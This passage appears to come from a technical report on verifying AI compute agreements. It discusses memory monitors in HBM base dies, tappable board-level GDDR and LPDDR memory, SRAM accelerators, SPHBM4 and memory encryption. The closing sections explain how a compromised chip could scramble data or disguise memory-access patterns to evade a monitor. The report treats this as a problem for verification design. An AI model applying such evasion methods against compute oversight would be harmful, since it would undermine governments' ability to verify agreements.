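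Publishing the design would help with both inspection and trust. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an open-source monitoring processor, which other companies could include in their chips, would take 10 to 40 person-years to design, a small effort for a government. But an open design for the monitor would not reveal the circuits that supply its data. NVIDIA would have to let both parties examine NVHBM's controller and link, and Counterpoint Research regards control of that layer as the product's commercial purpose.

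The most defensible arrangement would be an openly designed monitor in the data path of a standard base die, made by a memory company that neither party controls. Inspectors would check it by tearing down randomly chosen packages. A verifier would have more reason to trust this monitor than the accelerator's own reports, but less reason to trust it than a separate module, which inspectors can remove and examine without destroying an accelerator.

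### How long the older chips would matter

A built-in monitor cannot be added to accelerators that already exist. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers began work at the start of 2027, the transition would end between the autumn of 2030 and late 2034.

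The second part depends on how fast the stock of chips grows. Petrie and Aarne cite growth of about 2.3 times per year in the total computing power of installed NVIDIA chips. At that rate, and if no chips were retired, those installed before the new generation would provide about 11% of the total computing power after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. If growth slowed to 1.5 times per year, their share would take about 5.5 years to fall to 11%.

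NVHBM might shorten the first part, because a change to one base-die design could reach several companies' accelerators. But Micron's HBM4E is due in 2027, so a monitor that is not already well into development would probably have to wait for a later generation. AMD, Google and the Chinese manufacturers would also need to change their own designs.

Older chips would remain usable after newer ones displaced them. An H100 that is too slow for frontier training can still run a finished model or generate training text for a new one. An agreement that relied on built-in monitors would therefore need another way to check older accelerators, or would have to require their owners to shut them down.

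## Could accelerators use memory outside the package, where it can be tapped?

Designers could move the DRAM out of the package instead of adding a monitor inside it. Graphics cards have their memory chips on the circuit board around the processor, and so do a few new accelerators for running trained models. A verifier could reach the wires on such a board, and inspectors could examine or replace a monitor there without destroying the accelerator. The main drawback is lower bandwidth. Matching the HBM of one current NVIDIA GPU would take about 172 graphics memory chips, far more than a single processor can connect to.

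### GDDR and LPDDR compared with HBM

The main alternatives to HBM are GDDR, which memory makers developed for graphics cards, and LPDDR, a low-power type developed for phones. A GDDR7 chip has only 32 data wires, but each carries up to 32 gigabits per second. LPDDR5X wires run at about a third of that speed, but each package holds more data. The figures for single devices below come from *MemExplorer* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a tool for designing the memory of inference chips. The last three rows scale them up to 22 TB per second, the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU.

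| | HBM4 stack | GDDR7 chip | LPDDR5X package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 36 GB | 3 GB | 16 GB |
| Bandwidth | 2 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 76.8 GB/s |
| Energy to read one bit | 2.2 pJ | 5.6 pJ | 5 pJ |
| Devices needed for 22 TB/s | 11 | 172 | 287 |
| Total capacity of those devices | 396 GB | 516 GB | 4,592 GB |
| Power to read 22 TB/s | 390 W | 990 W | 880 W |

Rubin has 288 GB of HBM4, equivalent to eight of these stacks running faster than the table assumes. LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory, more than doubles the bandwidth of each package, but reaching 22 TB per second would still take 128 packages.

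Rubin's memory bandwidth of 22 TB per second is 176 trillion bits per second, so each picojoule per bit adds 176 watts. The energy per bit is less certain, especially for GDDR7. *TokenJoule* (2026), a model of the energy that AI workloads use, gives 10 picojoules per bit for GDDR7 and its link to the processor. In slides from a panel at Stanford (2026), Ralph Wittig of AMD Research gives about 12 picojoules per bit for memory on a board and 3.5 for HBM. With those estimates, board-level memory would need between 1,760 and 2,110 watts to match Rubin's bandwidth. A complete B200 accelerator, including its HBM, uses up to 1,200 watts.

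### Why 172 chips don't fit around one processor

At 14 by 12 mm each, 172 GDDR7 chips would cover 289 square centimetres, nearly half a sheet of A4 paper. That area does not include the wires between them or the circuits that supply their power. The chips also have to be close to the processor, because signals this fast weaken and distort within a few centimetres, so a larger board would not help.

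The chips would also need 5,504 data wires. Micron estimated in 2021 that the best boards could route about 384 memory data wires to one chip, and recent GDDR7 designs have 512. To carry 22 TB per second over 512 wires, each wire would need to run at 344 gigabits per second, more than ten times the speed of GDDR7.

The length of the processor's edges also limits the bandwidth it can get from memory outside the package. Wu and colleagues explain that memory connections leave a die along its sides, and that designers typically reserve two of the four sides for other links. The largest die that current manufacturing equipment can print in one exposure is about 26 by 33 mm, so its two long sides offer 66 mm. An LPDDR5X package needs about 4.1 mm of edge, so 16 packages fit and provide a total of 1.2 TB per second. Four HBM4 stacks fit in the same space and provide 8 TB per second.

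Wu and colleagues estimate that each GDDR7 chip needs 11 mm of die edge, which seems too high. At that length, the 16 chips on a 512-wire bus would need 176 mm, more than the 118 mm perimeter of the largest die, yet cards with such a bus exist. GDDR7 is therefore more practical than their estimate implies, although a 512-wire bus still provides only about 2 TB per second.

An operator could spread a training run over more processors. Eleven processors with GDDR7 would match the memory bandwidth of one Rubin GPU, but the operator would have to buy and power all of them and move more data between them. Lower bandwidth would slow some parts of training less than others. In the forward pass, as in prefill, an accelerator processes many tokens together, so it uses each weight it reads in many calculations. But it also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass, read them again, and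 update the weights. Frontier training would still be possible with board-level memory, but it would be slower and more expensive. Governments that wanted to slow AI development might accept that, but they would also have to deal with the HBM accelerators they already own.

### The accelerators that use it

Board-level memory is a better match for running finished models, and companies have a reason to try it because HBM's price is rising. Ma and Patterson found that HBM's price rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. Between 2022 and 2025, the price of DDR memory fell by about half on both measures.

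| Accelerator | Memory | Bandwidth | Intended work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB of GDDR7 | About 1.8 TB/s | Graphics and inference | On sale |
| NVIDIA Rubin CPX | 128 GB of GDDR7 | About 2 TB/s | Inference with long inputs | Announced in 2025, withdrawn in 2026 |
| Intel Crescent Island | 160–480 GB of LPDDR5X | Not disclosed | Inference, mainly prefill | Launch planned for late 2026 |
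| Qualcomm AI200 | 768 GB of LPDDR5X per card | About 7.4 TB/s per card | Inference | Announced in 2025, listed as active |

NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX for jobs such as video search, where an hour of footage can become a million tokens. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected it to have a tenth of the standard Rubin GPU's memory bandwidth and to use memory that cost less than half as much per gigabyte. That trade is reasonable for prefill, which depends more on arithmetic than on bandwidth. But NVIDIA's Ian Buck said at a press session, transcribed in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), that the company had "pulled" CPX to concentrate on a chip for decode. Buck still thought CPX was a good idea, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap* reports that it may return in 2028.

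Intel (2026) describes Crescent Island as a 350-watt, air-cooled card for PCIe slots. Intel justifies LPDDR5X by arguing that models now need more memory capacity but less bandwidth per token. According to ServeTheHome's *Intel Crescent Island 160GB to 480GB LPDDR5X AI GPU at Hot Chips* (2026), Intel compared Llama 2 70B with Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. Kimi K2's weights take up about seven times as much memory, but only about a quarter as many bytes are read per token.

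Crescent Island's bandwidth is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) estimates 684 GB per second from 640 data wires at 10.7 gigabits per second each, but those inputs give 856 GB per second. If each of the card's 20 memory chips has 64 data wires, like the packages in Wu and colleagues' table, the total would be about 1.5 TB per second. All three figures are well below an H100's 3 TB per second.

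The AI200 is a stronger counterexample. Qualcomm's *AI200* specifications give 0.414 PB per second for a rack of 56 cards, or 7.4 TB per second for each card, more than twice the H100's rate. Each card would need about 96 LPDDR5X packages at 76.8 GB per second each. That is six times as many as fit along two sides of the largest die, so each card presumably has several processors. A card still has only a third of Rubin's bandwidth, and Qualcomm (2025) launched the AI200 specifically for inference.

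*TokenJoule*'s simulations suggest that board-level memory could save energy in some inference services. They compare an A100's 40 GB of HBM with 128 GB of GDDR7 and 640 GB of LPDDR5X, all at the same bandwidth, for a model with 235 billion weights. When each user receives more than 20 tokens per second, HBM produces 12–15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7 and 25–29% more than LPDDR5X. At lower speeds, the larger memories allow bigger batches, and GDDR7 produces up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM. The comparison favours board-level memory because 40 GB is very little by current standards. Rubin has 288 GB of HBM, so capacity would limit it less.

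### Soldered memory has no slot

The tap on a server's DDR memory plugs into a socket, but accelerators with memory on the board generally have those memory chips soldered down. Leaked photographs in Tom's Hardware's *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis* show pads for 20 LPDDR5X chips on Crescent Island's board. Micron says the LPDDR5X on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper boards, which serves the CPU, is also soldered.

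Someone could still unsolder a chip, attach a thin board to the pads where it sat, and solder the chip on top. This is ordinary repair work, unlike detaching an HBM stack from a silicon interposer. But it would take a workshop, and doing it 20 times on each of thousands of cards would be slow and cause some failures.

Faster signals are also harder to probe here. The probe in the earlier example, with half a picofarad of capacitance, lengthens a signal's rise time by 55 picoseconds. That is about half the duration of an LPDDR5X bit, which lasts about 104 picoseconds at 9.6 gigabits per second. Each signal on a GDDR7 wire lasts less than 50 picoseconds, so the same probe would make it unreadable.

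Designing the monitor into the board would be better. A buffer chip could receive the signals, copy them and send them on at full strength, if the memory controller allowed for the delay. Each buffer on an LPDDR5X package would have to handle up to 77 GB per second, about twice the traffic of a DDR5-4800 module. Inspectors would also have to open some of the processors' packages to confirm that they contained no other memory.

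One of *TokenJoule*'s simulated designs has a suitable place for a monitor. Its LPDDR5X chips connect to the accelerator through separate link chips, which pass on every read and write. A monitor in those link chips would have access to all of the traffic, and inspectors could remove and examine the chips. The link uses 10.5 picojoules per bit, on top of the DRAM's 5. Together, memory and link would use about 190 watts at the simulated bandwidth of 1.555 TB per second, and 2,730 watts at Rubin's bandwidth.

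Removable LPDDR modules are also becoming available. AMD's *A Look Ahead* promotes one type, SOCAMM2, for saving energy in servers. A tap could fit between a module and its connector, much as with DDR. If a module had 128 data wires, each carrying 9.6 gigabits per second, 20 modules would match the bandwidth of an H100. Such modules might suit an inference accelerator designed for inspection, although AMD is promoting them for ordinary server memory.

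Using LPDDR does not guarantee that the memory can be tapped, because LPDDR can also go inside the package. AMD also sells a configurable chip, the Versal Premium Gen 2, with up to 32 GB of LPDDR5X in the package. AMD's reason is commercial, as this design uses up to 60% less board area. An agreement would therefore have to specify the memory's location as well as its type.

### Accelerators that keep the weights on the chip

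Some accelerators avoid DRAM almost entirely and store a model's weights in SRAM, the fast memory used for on-die caches. The Groq 3 LPU, the chip for which NVIDIA postponed Rubin CPX, has about 500 MB of SRAM. A rack of 256 holds 128 GB and, according to Wu and colleagues, can read it at 40 PB per second. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights would fill 140 of these chips. Once loaded, the weights would never cross a memory bus again, inside or outside a package.

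Even so, such a system could expose more of a workload than one with HBM. In the design Buck describes, the LPUs hold the weights and do part of each layer's work, while Rubin GPUs handle attention and keep the key-value caches in their HBM. The two types of chip exchange intermediate results at every layer. With two exchanges per layer, the 70-billion-weight model would send 2.6 MB per token, as it does with tensor parallelism. A tap on those links would record intermediate results that stay hidden when a model runs in one package. But Groq's links are fast and proprietary, and NVIDIA plans to replace them with NVLink in the next generation.

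An operator could run a whole model on LPUs, but Buck said a very large model with long inputs would need dozens of racks, compared with two LPU racks and one GPU rack in the combined system. Ma and Patterson describe the same limit for Cerebras, which makes a processor from an entire wafer. Language models soon outgrew that processor's on-chip memory. According to Wu and colleagues, Amazon now pairs Cerebras's processors with its own Trainium accelerators.

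Researchers are also working on moving DRAM even closer to the arithmetic by bonding it directly to the processor. Wittig's slides list an energy of about 0.2 picojoules per bit for this design, against 3.5 for HBM. If it succeeds commercially, future accelerators will have no memory wires, even on an interposer.

### SPHBM4 needs fewer wires but stays in the package

In July 2026, JEDEC published JESD330-4, the standard for SPHBM4, a variant of HBM4 that can do without a silicon interposer. SPHBM4 has 512 data wires instead of HBM4's 2,048, so each has to run at 32 gigabits per second to carry the same 2 TB per second. According to Tom's Hardware's *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, the standard allows speeds from 22.4 to 46 gigabits per second. The top speed would give 2.9 TB per second.

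SPHBM4's new base die keeps the 2,048 connections to the DRAM. Its circuits group HBM4's 32 channels into sets of four and send each set's 256 bits over 64 wires in four steps. The faster signals require features that ordinary HBM does not need, including circuits that compensate for distortion and a code that corrects errors in commands. These features may add a few nanoseconds to each access.

The contacts can be more than 90 micrometres apart, compared with about 55 for HBM3, and the wires can be up to 20 mm long. According to Electronic Design, the longer wires should let designers place three stacks along a 25 mm edge instead of two.

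But the organic substrate that carries these wires is part of the package, so an outside device would still have nothing to connect to. A 20 mm wire can connect neighbouring chips on the substrate, but it is too short to go down through the package, across a circuit board to a separate memory device, and back. Eight stacks would also have 4,096 data wires, more than the total number of solder balls under Socionext's processor.

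Tom's Hardware expects SPHBM4 to be a niche product and leading accelerators to keep using HBM4 and its successors. SPHBM4 might matter more in China, where packaging companies do not offer the advanced interposers that HBM requires. Chinese manufacturers would still need HBM4 DRAM, which only Samsung, SK hynix and Micron can make.

### A bus that thieves can tap too

Moving the memory onto the board would also help anyone trying to steal the model. The model's 70 GB of weights would cross the bus every time the accelerator generated a token, and a thief with physical access could record them. Companies would therefore want to encrypt the traffic, as NVIDIA does on the RTX PRO 6000.

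Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's HBM traffic would take 11% of the chip's computing power, assuming the chip does the encryption on its ordinary arithmetic circuits. By the same calculation, encrypting Rubin's 22 TB per second of HBM traffic would take 1,650 trillion operations per second, about four-fifths of an H100's total computing power.

In practice, designers would add dedicated encryption circuits. A circuit that encrypts one 16-byte block per cycle, at a billion cycles per second, handles 16 GB per second. An accelerator with 2 TB per second of GDDR7 bandwidth would need 125 of them, and Rubin would need 1,375 for its HBM. Board-level memory needs fewer of these circuits than HBM because it carries less traffic.

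The encryption method affects what a monitor needs to decrypt memory traffic. With AES-XTS, which server CPUs use, a monitor can decrypt a block with only the key and the address. Yang and Jog describe the main alternative, counter mode, which encrypts data the same way AES-GCM does on fast links. The memory controller can generate the random-looking bits that decrypt the data while the data are still in transit, which hides some of the delay. A monitor would need each block's current counter as well as the key. It would have to copy the counters from the bus or work them out by counting writes.

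As with link encryption, the prover could share the keys only if the chip's designer provided a way to export them, and the monitor would then hold keys worth stealing. Alternatively, the monitor could sit between the accelerator and the memory and encrypt the traffic, as *ccAI*'s module does for PCIe. The wires between the accelerator and the monitor would still carry plaintext, so they would need physical protection.

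Petrie and Aarne's secure enclosure could protect memory outside the package from tapping. They think an enclosure that only reveals tampering is enough for verification, because a prover would have to open many devices to hide a large job. Such an enclosure would protect less well against theft, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and may not care about leaving evidence. To prevent theft, the enclosure might have to erase the data or disable the accelerator when someone breaks in, but not during ordinary maintenance.

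A monitor could also collect useful information without any keys, because ordinary memory encryption leaves the addresses readable and a tap could record the pattern of accesses. An accelerator reads the weights repeatedly without changing them when it runs a finished model, but rewrites them at every step in training. The monitor could look for this difference and count the passes over the weights, while the model stayed secret. However, the monitor could not tell an approved model from a forbidden one of the same size, and a prover could disguise the pattern by copying data around in memory.

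### An accelerator can scramble what it writes

Even with the keys, a monitor could fail to recognize a hidden model if a compromised chip scrambled it before passing it to the official encryption circuits. The monitor would decrypt the traffic correctly but get numbers that looked meaningless. The scrambling could be much simpler than AES, such as flipping bits in a secret pattern. Programs that use compressed weights already convert each number after reading it from memory, so reversing the flips at the same time would add little work.

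The monitor should therefore treat unexplained data as suspicious instead of searching for data that resembles a forbidden model. Approved weights should match the declared version exactly. Any tolerance for rounding in key-value caches and intermediate results would again leave room for hidden data, for example in the last digits, which nobody expects to match.

Tapping the accelerator's link to the CPU as well as monitoring its memory would make software scrambling harder to hide, because the kernel that unscrambled the data would have to cross that link. If the chip itself did the scrambling, the kernels would look normal, so the verifier would have to find the extra circuits by taking chips apart, or rely on the prover's failure to explain what was in the memory.
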